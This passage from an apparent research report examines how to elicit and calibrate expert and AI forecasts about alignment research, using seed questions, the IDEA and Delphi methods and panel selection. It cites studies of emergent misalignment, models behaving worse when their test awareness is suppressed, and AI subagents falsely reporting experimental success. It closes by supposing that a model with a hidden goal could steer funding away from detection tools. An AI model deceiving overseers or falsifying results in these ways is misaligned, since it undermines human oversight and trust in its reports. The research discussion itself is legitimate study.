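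In a field this small, it is hard to keep the results behind seed questions from the experts. Alignment researchers read each other's drafts and often announce findings on social media before writing them up. In June 2025 Owain Evans, whose team had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, told AXRP (2025) that the results for a newer model, GPT-4.1, had been posted only on Twitter. An organiser who searched only published papers would have thought those results were still secret. After each answer, the organisers should ask whether the expert had already seen the result. If anyone had, they should drop the question for the whole panel, so they need a few spare seed questions.

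The seed questions should vary in difficulty too. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. If every expert knows that the next model will score between 97% and 99%, a question about its score can't separate good judges from bad ones.

Choosing only surprising results would be worse, because it would make good experts look bad. Surprising results are more likely to be published and noticed by organisers. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer for nine out of ten experiments in her field. If five of the ten seeds come from the experiments she gets wrong, her ranges will contain only four or five of the ten answers, and she will look more overconfident than Ben. The organisers can avoid this by drawing seeds at random from a list of planned experiments before anyone knows the results.

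Each question must also specify how researchers will measure the answer. Evans's team got misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions registered in advance, and 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. An expert asked for "the rate of misaligned answers" could be right about one figure and badly wrong about the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that standard safety benchmarks measure a model at a single point in time, and so mix up the effects of new training with the model's earlier behaviour. Seed questions about training should therefore ask how much the model's behaviour changes from before training to after.

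### Twelve forecasts of an AI agent's research

In the nearest thing to a trial run, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to write a paper of their own, and authors from the original teams graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

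Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators on the study said what they expected. They knew how the organisers had set up the agents but not which research questions the agents would get.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better | Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Median 60% chance of minor findings that interest the original authors | Yes |
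| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Yes |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors the agents couldn't resolve | No, the agents fixed every technical fault but one themselves |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting mistakes | Yes, both papers broke the page limit |
| 7 of 11 expected cherry-picked results | No evidence of it |
| 4 of 11 expected false reports about an experiment's success | None in the final drafts, though subagents made five that the main agent caught |
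| 2 of 11 expected a catastrophic action | None reported |

The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% for both questions that asked for a probability. Their Brier scores were 0.09 and 0.16, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The majority was right on four of the other six questions. The collaborators correctly expected the agents to show poor research judgement, but underestimated the agents' engineering and their honesty about negative results.

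Two probabilities are far too few to show who forecasts well, and the respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Some questions were also too vague to score. For example, half the respondents thought the agents would review their own work productively. The agents' reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so respondents on both sides of the question could say they were right.

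Two of the study's twelve forecasters, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, also reviewed one of the agents' papers. A formal exercise should avoid this overlap, because a reviewer who has predicted a rejection has a small reason to give one. There is no sign that it affected the verdict in this study, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could check.

Asking experts whether an alignment paper will get into a major conference would work badly as a general type of seed question, as Kirgis and colleagues explain. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An expert could therefore judge the research perfectly and still do poorly on such a question.

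### Predicting emergent misalignment

*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's account of a survey his team ran before publishing its discovery, which it called emergent misalignment. Researchers read a long list of possible experimental results and rated how surprising each would be. The list mixed the team's real findings with other plausible ones, so respondents couldn't tell which had happened. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's praise for Hitler and its hostility to humans.

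Organisers should copy the idea of hiding real results in a list of plausible alternatives, but they can't score ratings of surprise for accuracy. If respondents had instead given a range for the percentage of misaligned answers in each experiment, the team could have tested the respondents' calibration. The alternatives would also need to be real experiments, since the team can't score predictions about experiments that nobody has run.

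The reactions afterwards show why the organisers need to record forecasts beforehand. Many people on Twitter said they had expected the result. Even the referees for *Nature*, which published a version of the paper, disagreed about whether it was surprising. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another at first described the observation as original but of questionable significance. In the second round, this referee wrote that the result wasn't surprising, because a 2024 paper had already found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse requests. That argument may be fair, but nobody can tell whether it would have led the referee to predict the result.

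*On Emergent Misalignment* includes one numerical forecast from the time. In a discussion of further experiments, the language model Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one that has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) later found the effect in two base models, but in only one of two training runs for each. Claude's forecast was right if one run is enough and wrong if the effect has to be consistent, so it can't be scored without a rule written in advance.

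### Eighty-eight experts and a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task.

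Before the results came out, 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and predicted its outcome. On average, the economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39% and the machine learning experts by 38%. The programmers expected 24%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

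This question was well made and had a precise answer. Most of the experts could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, and about a third could earn $100. But each expert gave only a single best guess, which doesn't show whether they thought a slowdown was quite possible or ruled it out. A calibration test would have scored those two views very differently. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that the payment rule wasn't quite proper, because payments couldn't fall below zero.

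The programmers' forecasts illustrate the risk of choosing seed questions that are only loosely related to the target. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations between predicted and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Seed questions about task lengths would have made them seem like good judges of their own work, even though they were wrong about whether AI would speed it up.

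METR (2026) then ran a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. In its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models materially speed developers up.

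If organisers had used this second trial as a seed, an expert who predicted a 40% saving might have been right about the actual saving but wrong about METR's estimate. The question should therefore ask for the figure that METR will publish, and experts should know how the trial recruits people so that they can allow for the bias. The organisers should also decide beforehand what happens if the researchers disown their result. If they decide after seeing the result, they could keep or drop the question to suit an expert they favour.

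### Where the answers could come from

Unpublished experiments are the quickest source of seed questions. A research team could give its results to a third party, who would keep them secret until the panel had answered. The questions could test the exact skills a funder cares about, such as predicting how well debate works with weaker judges. The team's colleagues couldn't serve on the panel, which is a drawback when a few laboratories employ many of the best people. The organisers would also depend on teams handing over all their results, including those from failed experiments.

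Replications of published work are easier to keep secret, because the organisers can commission them. In social science, people have predicted replication results fairly well. In the Social Sciences Replication Project, published in 2018, research teams repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them succeeded. Researchers had traded beforehand in a prediction market on which ones would, and prices were much higher on average for the experiments that did. But those traders were mostly judging whether an effect was real at all, whereas in alignment it is often harder to predict which models will show the effect.

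Emergent misalignment is a good example. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where it was originally strongest, then tried 12 open models. Only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Yet *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that every model in a different set of four became misaligned after training on each of three datasets. An expert who asked only whether the original finding was sound would have had little idea what to expect from either study.

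Replications can also overturn an explanation. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers then found that this was largely due to differences in answer length in the training data. Once they evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. Asking experts to estimate the effect before and after such a correction would test whether they can spot a weak experiment.

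Seed questions about results on the next generation of models come closest to asking whether an agenda will work on stronger systems. Evans recalled that on the eight selected questions, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 raised misaligned answers from 20% to about 60%, though he wasn't sure of the exact figure. Experts could have predicted that number without any chance of a leak if they had answered before OpenAI released GPT-4.1. However, the organisers have to wait for the next model, and they lose the seed if the developer delays it or stops outsiders from fine-tuning it.

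Laboratories' own milestones have clear dates, but questions about them mostly test knowledge of the laboratory rather than of alignment research. For example, Anthropic reached its goal for automated jailbreak-finding 87 days early. Someone who predicted that may have understood the research, or may just have known how many people were working on it and how cautiously the company sets deadlines. Knowing about staffing and deadlines helps in judging whether a tool will be ready in time and whether developers will adopt it, but is a poor guide to whether the tool will work on a model that is trying to deceive its developers.

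For an exercise with 15 seeds, a reasonable mix might be six unpublished results, four replications, four results on new models and one milestone. No evidence supports these exact numbers. They reflect the view that most seeds should test technical judgement, and that the exercise shouldn't depend on several companies releasing models on schedule.

### Six specimen seeds

The questions below assume the panel answers in January 2027. Experts would give the usual three percentiles for each question. The experiments are hypothetical unless the question names a planned one. The last column shows the closest earlier result, which every expert would receive.

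| Question | Unit | Answer due | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team trains one copy of a new open model on insecure code and another on secure code. How much lower will the first copy score on Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 test prompts? | Points on a scale of 0 to 10 | 30 April 2027 | 1.0 to 4.4 in the two models that showed a consistent effect |
| A team repeats *Alignment Pretraining* with a model ten times as large. After training designed to misalign both, how much lower will the specially pretrained model's rate of misaligned answers be than an ordinary model's? | Percentage points | 31 May 2027 | No meaningful protection in four models |
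| Researchers suppress a newly released Claude model's ability to recognise tests. How much will its rate of misaligned behaviour rise? | Percentage points | 30 June 2027 | A rise from 0% to about 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Two copies of a named model debate 200 unpublished physics questions. What percentage will judges with no physics training answer correctly? | Percent | 31 March 2027 | The same judges' score without a debate |
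| Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. What average score will human reviewers give the agents' papers? | Points on a scale of 1 to 6 | 30 June 2027 | 1.5 for two papers |
| How many days before or after its deadline will Anthropic record the next goal in its safety roadmap as complete? | Days | 90 days after the deadline | 87 days early |

Each question needs a page of rules for settling its answer. For the insecure code seed, the rules would name the model, the training data and the AI system that scores the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their judge. When they had a second model score 100 of the same answers, the two models agreed only moderately, so a change of judge could change the result. For the roadmap seed, the organisers could count any goal still open after 90 days as 90 days late, because dropping it would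 remove the cases in which pessimists were right.

The set covers interpretability, scalable oversight and automated research, but has no seed question on theory. Theoretical results are hard to quantify, and a question such as "How many months will this proof take?" would mainly test people's knowledge of the mathematicians involved. A theorist could reasonably object that the panel's weights don't measure its members' judgement about her field.

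The first two questions are also related, because someone with a mistaken theory of emergent misalignment would probably answer both incorrectly. The full set should therefore include only a few seed questions on emergent misalignment, even though that subject has recently produced more suitable results than most.

### Insight or trend-watching?

A sceptic might object that these seed questions would reward people who follow the latest models closely and expect recent trends to continue. Such people could get high weights without understanding why any alignment method works.

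The best evidence for this objection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares participants with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

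If these 38 questions had been used as seeds, simple rules calculated in a spreadsheet could have received more weight than most of the panellists. The Institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Seed questions about alignment experiments might not have this weakness, but organisers shouldn't assume they are free of it.

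On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

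The experts did better on all four questions, with an average of 24.6% against 9.7%. This isn't clear evidence of expertise, because a single correct belief, that language models would improve quickly, would have helped on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well across all 38 questions. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on extinction.

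The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel called LEAP, which regularly asks experts and superforecasters about AI. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes wide disagreement among the panel's members. The median forecast for AI's performance on a hard set of programming problems was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The Institute hopes to identify the most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics. It doesn't seem to have published any scores yet.

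Following trends doesn't always work, though. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI shortened programming tasks by 56% and 21%. These average 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted for METR's trial. This may be a coincidence, but anyone who extended the earlier results would have made the same mistake as the experts. To get the answer right, a forecaster had to notice what was different about veteran programmers working on large projects they already knew well.

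*Alignment Pretraining* reports another result that forecasters could easily get wrong. After harmful training, models that had started with much lower rates of misalignment had no meaningful advantage over the others, though it was natural to expect one. A forecaster who thought that pretraining sets a model's default behaviour, which later training can easily overwrite, would have had a reason to predict this result.

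Organisers can check their seeds by adding an imaginary panellist that follows a simple rule. For each question, it takes the earlier result as its median and bases its range on how much such results have varied in the past. If this panellist scores as well as the best humans, the seeds mostly measure knowledge of past results. Organisers should run this check on a pilot set and, if the seeds fail, change the type of question. Removing individual seeds after seeing the answers would again select for surprising results.

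Questions about the difference between two methods are less affected by the general trend, because progress in AI tends to raise the results of both. Four of the specimens therefore ask for a comparison or supply a baseline from the same experiment. But these questions may be too hard to be useful. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 25 human experts judged which of two ideas about language processing would work better, and they were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. A specially trained language model got 64.4% right, so the descriptions contained useful clues that the experts as a group missed.

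Some forecasts are weak seed questions because a forecaster could get them right by extrapolating a trend, without a real theory. Soon after Evans's team announced its discovery of emergent misalignment, a commentator who posts as Janus predicted that the effect would be weaker in weaker models and stronger in stronger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein later found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Janus deserves credit for predicting this in advance, but someone who assumed that everything gets stronger in bigger models would have said the same. Janus also predicted that in stronger models the side effects would depend less on whether something seems good or evil. This would make a much better seed question if someone could define a measurement for it, because the forecaster would need a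 theory of what the model had learned.

Knowledge of trends is still worth testing for questions about timing. A funder needs to know whether a tool will be ready before the systems it is meant for, and the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold would have been poor guides to that. The organisers could score seeds about the pace of AI separately and use those scores only for timing questions. They would then need perhaps 15 seeds of each kind, and most experts could not answer that many carefully in a day.

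## Who should answer, and how should they be questioned?

Organisers have to choose a panel before they can use seed questions to find out who judges well. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations help in finding candidates but are very poor guides to who will give good estimates. Their main criterion is whether a person can understand the questions. After that they look for variety in specialism, education and background. They recommend 10 to 20 people, because a group's estimates improve only slightly once it has 6 to 12 members.

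### Four groups of candidates

Researchers working on an agenda know the most about it. They have seen the failed experiments that never became papers, and they know whether the team is about to lose its best people. But most of them joined because they expected the agenda to work, and some of those who lost faith in it will have left. So those who remain would probably be optimistic even if their jobs and grants didn't depend on the answer.

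Alignment researchers who work on other agendas know the arguments and can spot weaknesses that insiders have stopped noticing. They may be biased for or against the agenda they are judging. A debate researcher, for example, may be competing with an interpretability team for the same grant, but may also share the team's assumptions, such as that much stronger AI systems will resemble today's.

Other machine learning researchers have seen many promising techniques stop working when models grew or their design changed, and few have careers that depend on an alignment agenda. But many have never thought hard about a model that is trying to deceive its testers, so some will dismiss the problem and others will answer without quite understanding the question.

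Superforecasters are practised at giving probabilities and usually have no stake in the result, but they are weaker on technical knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants thought some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but doubted this would hold for highly technical and novel questions about AI. Superforecasters also rely on what insiders publish, which includes more successes than failures.

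These strengths suit different steps between a technical result and lower risk. Alignment researchers are best placed to judge whether a tool for finding hidden goals will reach its detection target. Other machine learning researchers may be better at judging whether it will work on a much larger model, and superforecasters at judging whether companies will meet deadlines and adopt it. The organisers could ask each group only the questions it knows most about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* took this approach in a Delphi study, where 272 experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. The paper warns that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

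For a panel of about 15, it would be safer to ask everyone every question and report each group's answers separately. If the insiders say 60% and the other three groups all say about 15%, the funder needs to know that.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

Doctors planning trials of rare-disease treatments have a similar problem, because few people know the disease and some of those who do will be running the trial. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises giving priority to impartial experts who aren't involved. Following that advice strictly in alignment would exclude the only people who know about the unpublished failures. Insiders could instead serve as witnesses, who supply evidence and answer the panel's questions but whose estimates don't count.

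If the organisers include insiders' estimates, they should publish the result with and without them. Suppose three insiders put an agenda's chance of success at 60% and nine outsiders put it at 15%. The average is about 26% with the insiders and 15% without them.

Seed questions can't reveal this kind of bias. An insider gains nothing by exaggerating on a seed question, since a wrong answer lowers her score. But exaggerating on the target question might win her a grant, and nobody will know the right answer for years. She could earn a high weight honestly and then use it to support her own project. Organisers therefore need to check for conflicts separately, by asking each candidate to declare employers, grants, pending applications, shares in AI companies, close collaborators and any competition for the same funding. They should decide before the first round which of these would disqualify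 an estimate.

People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording why people decline, to check whether their reasons are related to their views. If the most pessimistic researchers refuse because they consider every current agenda hopeless, the panel will be too optimistic even if its members answer honestly. One trial that Jiang and colleagues describe selected its experts at random, which would also be feasible in a field with a few hundred active researchers. In their version of the procedure, the person who needs the answer also recruits the experts. For alignment, that person would be the funder, who may already have spent millions on the agenda, so someone else should choose the experts.

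Anonymity protects experts whose honest answers would displease their employers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that three researchers dismissed that October feared that communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. A researcher at any laboratory might reasonably hesitate to sign an estimate that its main safety plan has a 5% chance of working.

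Hemming and colleagues recommend codenames, which experts can choose for themselves. The organisers still have to know who everyone is to check for conflicts of interest and match seed scores to target answers. In a field this small, codenames may not be enough, because an expert who mentions an unpublished result has largely identified herself. Anonymity also makes it harder for readers to see the interests of the expert behind an estimate. The organisers could label each estimate "works on this agenda", "competes for the same funding" or "no declared interest", provided each group has enough members that the label doesn't identify anyone.

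The Delphi team argued that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limited the influence of individual interests. This works for one person's interest in a panel of hundreds, but not for an interest that most members share. A panel of alignment researchers would share an interest in continued funding for alignment.

### One session, from briefing to report

IDEA, a Melbourne procedure in which experts answer, discuss and answer again, would suit a small alignment panel. Jiang and colleagues chose it for rare diseases partly because that field, like alignment, has few known quantities to use in seed questions. They rejected the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts meet in person and combine their judgements through discussion, because flying in specialists from several countries costs too much. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*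 reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. Of IDEA's uses so far, this is probably the closest to judging an alignment agenda.

Suppose the funder from the earlier example wants to know how often the interpretability tool will find planted goals by the end of 2028. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, with at most 20 to 30 questions. A coordinator runs the project, a facilitator leads the meetings, an analyst processes the numbers, and the funder is the "problem owner". Two experts from outside the panel check the questions for ambiguity.

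The panel first meets for a briefing, usually by video. The facilitator explains why the funder needs numbers and acknowledges that many experts dislike giving them. Members then try a practice question, such as predicting the temperature at noon tomorrow. Until everyone has answered the real questions once, members may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but may not discuss the questions with each other.

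The two guides differ on when to give experts the evidence. Jiang and colleagues send a dossier in advance to save time. Hemming and colleagues prefer to wait until after the first round, because people tend to anchor on numbers they have just read, even irrelevant ones. Waiting seems better for alignment, where the agenda's own team will have written much of the evidence. Waiting would also show how much the dossier changed people's minds.

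In the first round, each expert answers four questions alone:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible percentage of test models in which the tool will find the planted goal?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible percentage?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true figure will fall between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how things could go unusually badly or well before they settle on a best estimate. The word "plausible" discourages them from answering 0 and 100, a range that can't be wrong but isn't useful.

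Experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts all the ranges to one level. If L, U and B are the lowest, highest and best values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the level the analyst wants, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 50%, a high estimate of 90% and a best estimate of 80%, and is 60% confident that the true value lies between the low and high estimates. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 90/60 = 1.5. The new range runs from 80 − 30 × 1.5 = 35% to 80 + 10 × 1.5 = 95%. The analyst cuts off any limit that falls below 0% or above 100%. An expert who thinks the new range is wrong can change it in the second round.

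Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting people choose a confidence level and then changing it reduced overconfidence compared with asking for ranges at a fixed level. If the organisers also want to use Cooke's weights, they must tell the experts that the best estimate means the median, because IDEA does not specify this. They should also ask the seed questions in the same four steps.

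For a yes-or-no event, such as whether a laboratory will adopt the tool, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. They are not also asked how confident they are in those probabilities, because few people can answer that sensibly.

The analyst then shows everyone's ranges on one graph, under codenames. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a best estimate of 0.50 or less, but the other estimate was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Discussion can thus quickly correct a misunderstanding or a slip. However, using the median, which is less sensitive to extremes, would also have removed most of the error, because the median of the first answers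 was already 0.50 or lower.

In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure that high or that low. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether people read the question differently, and nobody has to agree. The facilitator also has to stop confident talkers from taking over. Jiang and colleagues found 15 minutes enough for two quantities, so at that rate 20 questions would take about two and a half hours. The organisers should leave the seeds out of this discussion, because otherwise a poor judge could copy a good one and earn the same score.

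Everyone then answers again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers. Hemming and colleagues exclude people who drop out after the first round, so an alignment exercise should report the dropouts' first-round answers in case most of them were pessimists. The experts check and approve the results before publication. The final report includes each expert's second estimate, the combined estimate, and a record of each step.

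### Three rounds with 272 experts

A Delphi study works better for large groups because nobody has to meet. The MIT-based project behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ran three online rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies among them. After each round, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

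Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments took no extra measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%. The figure for misaligned AI fell by eight points, to 9%.

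This eight-point fall is not an estimate of what alignment work could achieve. The team defined pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, and accepted that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured better interpretability tools and another a new liability law. The team also didn't ask the experts which mitigations would work, but suggests a separate Delphi study on that question. Such a study would be much closer to an assessment of alignment agendas.

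The panel's composition may have raised its probability estimates. Of the 826 people the team could confirm had received an invitation, 163 took part, so the other 109 participants came through a public form or professional networks. The team thought that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than the field as a whole. It also chose specialists over forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. It accepted that this might make the probabilities less well calibrated, and the study had no seed questions to check their calibration.

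For a single agenda, IDEA has two advantages over Delphi. Experts can question each other directly, and a dozen good candidates are enough. Delphi gives better protection to people who fear being recognised, because nobody hears them argue. An organiser could run a Delphi study across the whole field to find out which agendas experts disagree about, then use IDEA on two or three of them.

### Do the experts mean the same thing?

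One of the Delphi study's questions was still unclear after three rounds of feedback. The experts had to say who was responsible for addressing risks to the welfare of AI systems. Some took this to mean harm to the AI systems, and others harm to people. The team left the topic out of its main charts.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to prevent such misunderstandings by starting with cards instead of probabilities. Its members were diagramming the main disputes about AI risk and how each one affects the others. They eventually wanted experts' probabilities for the diagram, but decided that asking for them at that stage would be premature. Asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, for example, is unhelpful if experts mean different things by the term or don't think it is a valid concept.

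They therefore adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives a set of cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the reasons along the way. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks why certain cards go together and whether other researchers would agree. The expert doesn't have to accept anyone else's categories, so the piles can reveal a difference the organisers hadn't thought to ask about.

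Suppose that, in a card sort for an alignment exercise, one researcher puts "hidden goal" next to "planted by testers" and another puts it next to "arises in training". When asked how often a tool will find hidden goals, the first might answer 90% and the second 20%, though they agree about every experiment. Without the card sort, the organisers would mistake this difference in vocabulary for a disagreement about interpretability. After seeing the sort, they would know to ask separately about planted goals and goals that arise in training.

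When the project team described the method, they had tried it only on themselves and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results except in long written discussions. Still, an hour of sorting per person would be manageable for a panel of 15, and the organisers only need to learn enough from it to rewrite the ambiguous questions.

### AI forecasters match the best humans on ordinary questions

Language models could serve as some of the panelists. They are inexpensive and always available, which matters in a field with few experts. On ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election or what a share price will be next month, they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

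In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The Institute had already warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

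A contest on Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four professionals still scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so an organiser should pick a few AI forecasters with good records instead of averaging every one available.

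Some sceptics have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he has since worked with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a small panel of AI models on catastrophic risk. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the unweighted median of four leading models' forecasts. On 10 September 2026 the models gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The last column shows how the Institute's human expert panel answered a similar question in May and June.

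| By | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts were more pessimistic than the people's, and nobody can yet say which group is right. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share errors that taking the median can't remove.

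AI panellists would have the clear advantage of being easier to test than human experts in an alignment exercise. Testing a panellist on yes-or-no forecasts can take hundreds of seed questions, far more than a human expert will answer. A model can answer them all in an afternoon, and the organisers can repeat the test whenever a new model appears.

### Why an alignment panel is harder for them

Most questions about an agenda are conditional, such as how likely developers are to adopt the tool if it works. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. The Institute is preparing a better test.

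Whether an agenda lowers risk is harder still to judge, because it is a question of cause and effect. If laboratories adopt a monitoring tool mainly after their models have started to misbehave, disasters could be more common among laboratories with the tool, even if it prevents many of them. Alexander describes a possible solution in which an AI forecasts many combinations of circumstances and compares cases that differ only in the one being studied. To find out whether AI systems can do this, the Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

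Like human forecasters, AI systems keep underestimating progress in AI. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within that time. Adding AI forecasters to a panel of superforecasters might therefore repeat the same error on questions about whether a safety tool will be ready in time.

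Seed questions need extra care when models answer them. The organisers can ask a human expert whether she has already seen a result, but a model may have been trained on it without being able to report this. A high score could then reflect recall rather than good judgement. A model with web access could also look up the answer. ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, as Epoch AI explains. An alignment exercise should do the same, which would rule out most replications of old results, except those that haven't been run yet. Unpublished results would be usable only if no copy had reached the training data.

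Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling were keen to find out whether language models could stand in for human experts. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also cites research in which models favoured well-documented subjects and different models gave inconsistent answers. The first flaw is a problem for judging alignment agendas, because an agenda with hundreds of enthusiastic posts in the training data could look more promising than one that two theorists have described in a single paper. The participants also expected policymakers to trust AI estimates less than human ones, even if they were equally accurate.

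They worried most about circularity, because the model giving the estimate is the same kind of system as those under assessment. An alignment panel would face this problem most directly. For example, a funder might ask a model how likely a tool is to detect hidden goals in similar models. If the model has a hidden goal, its answer could steer money away from the tools that would detect that goal.

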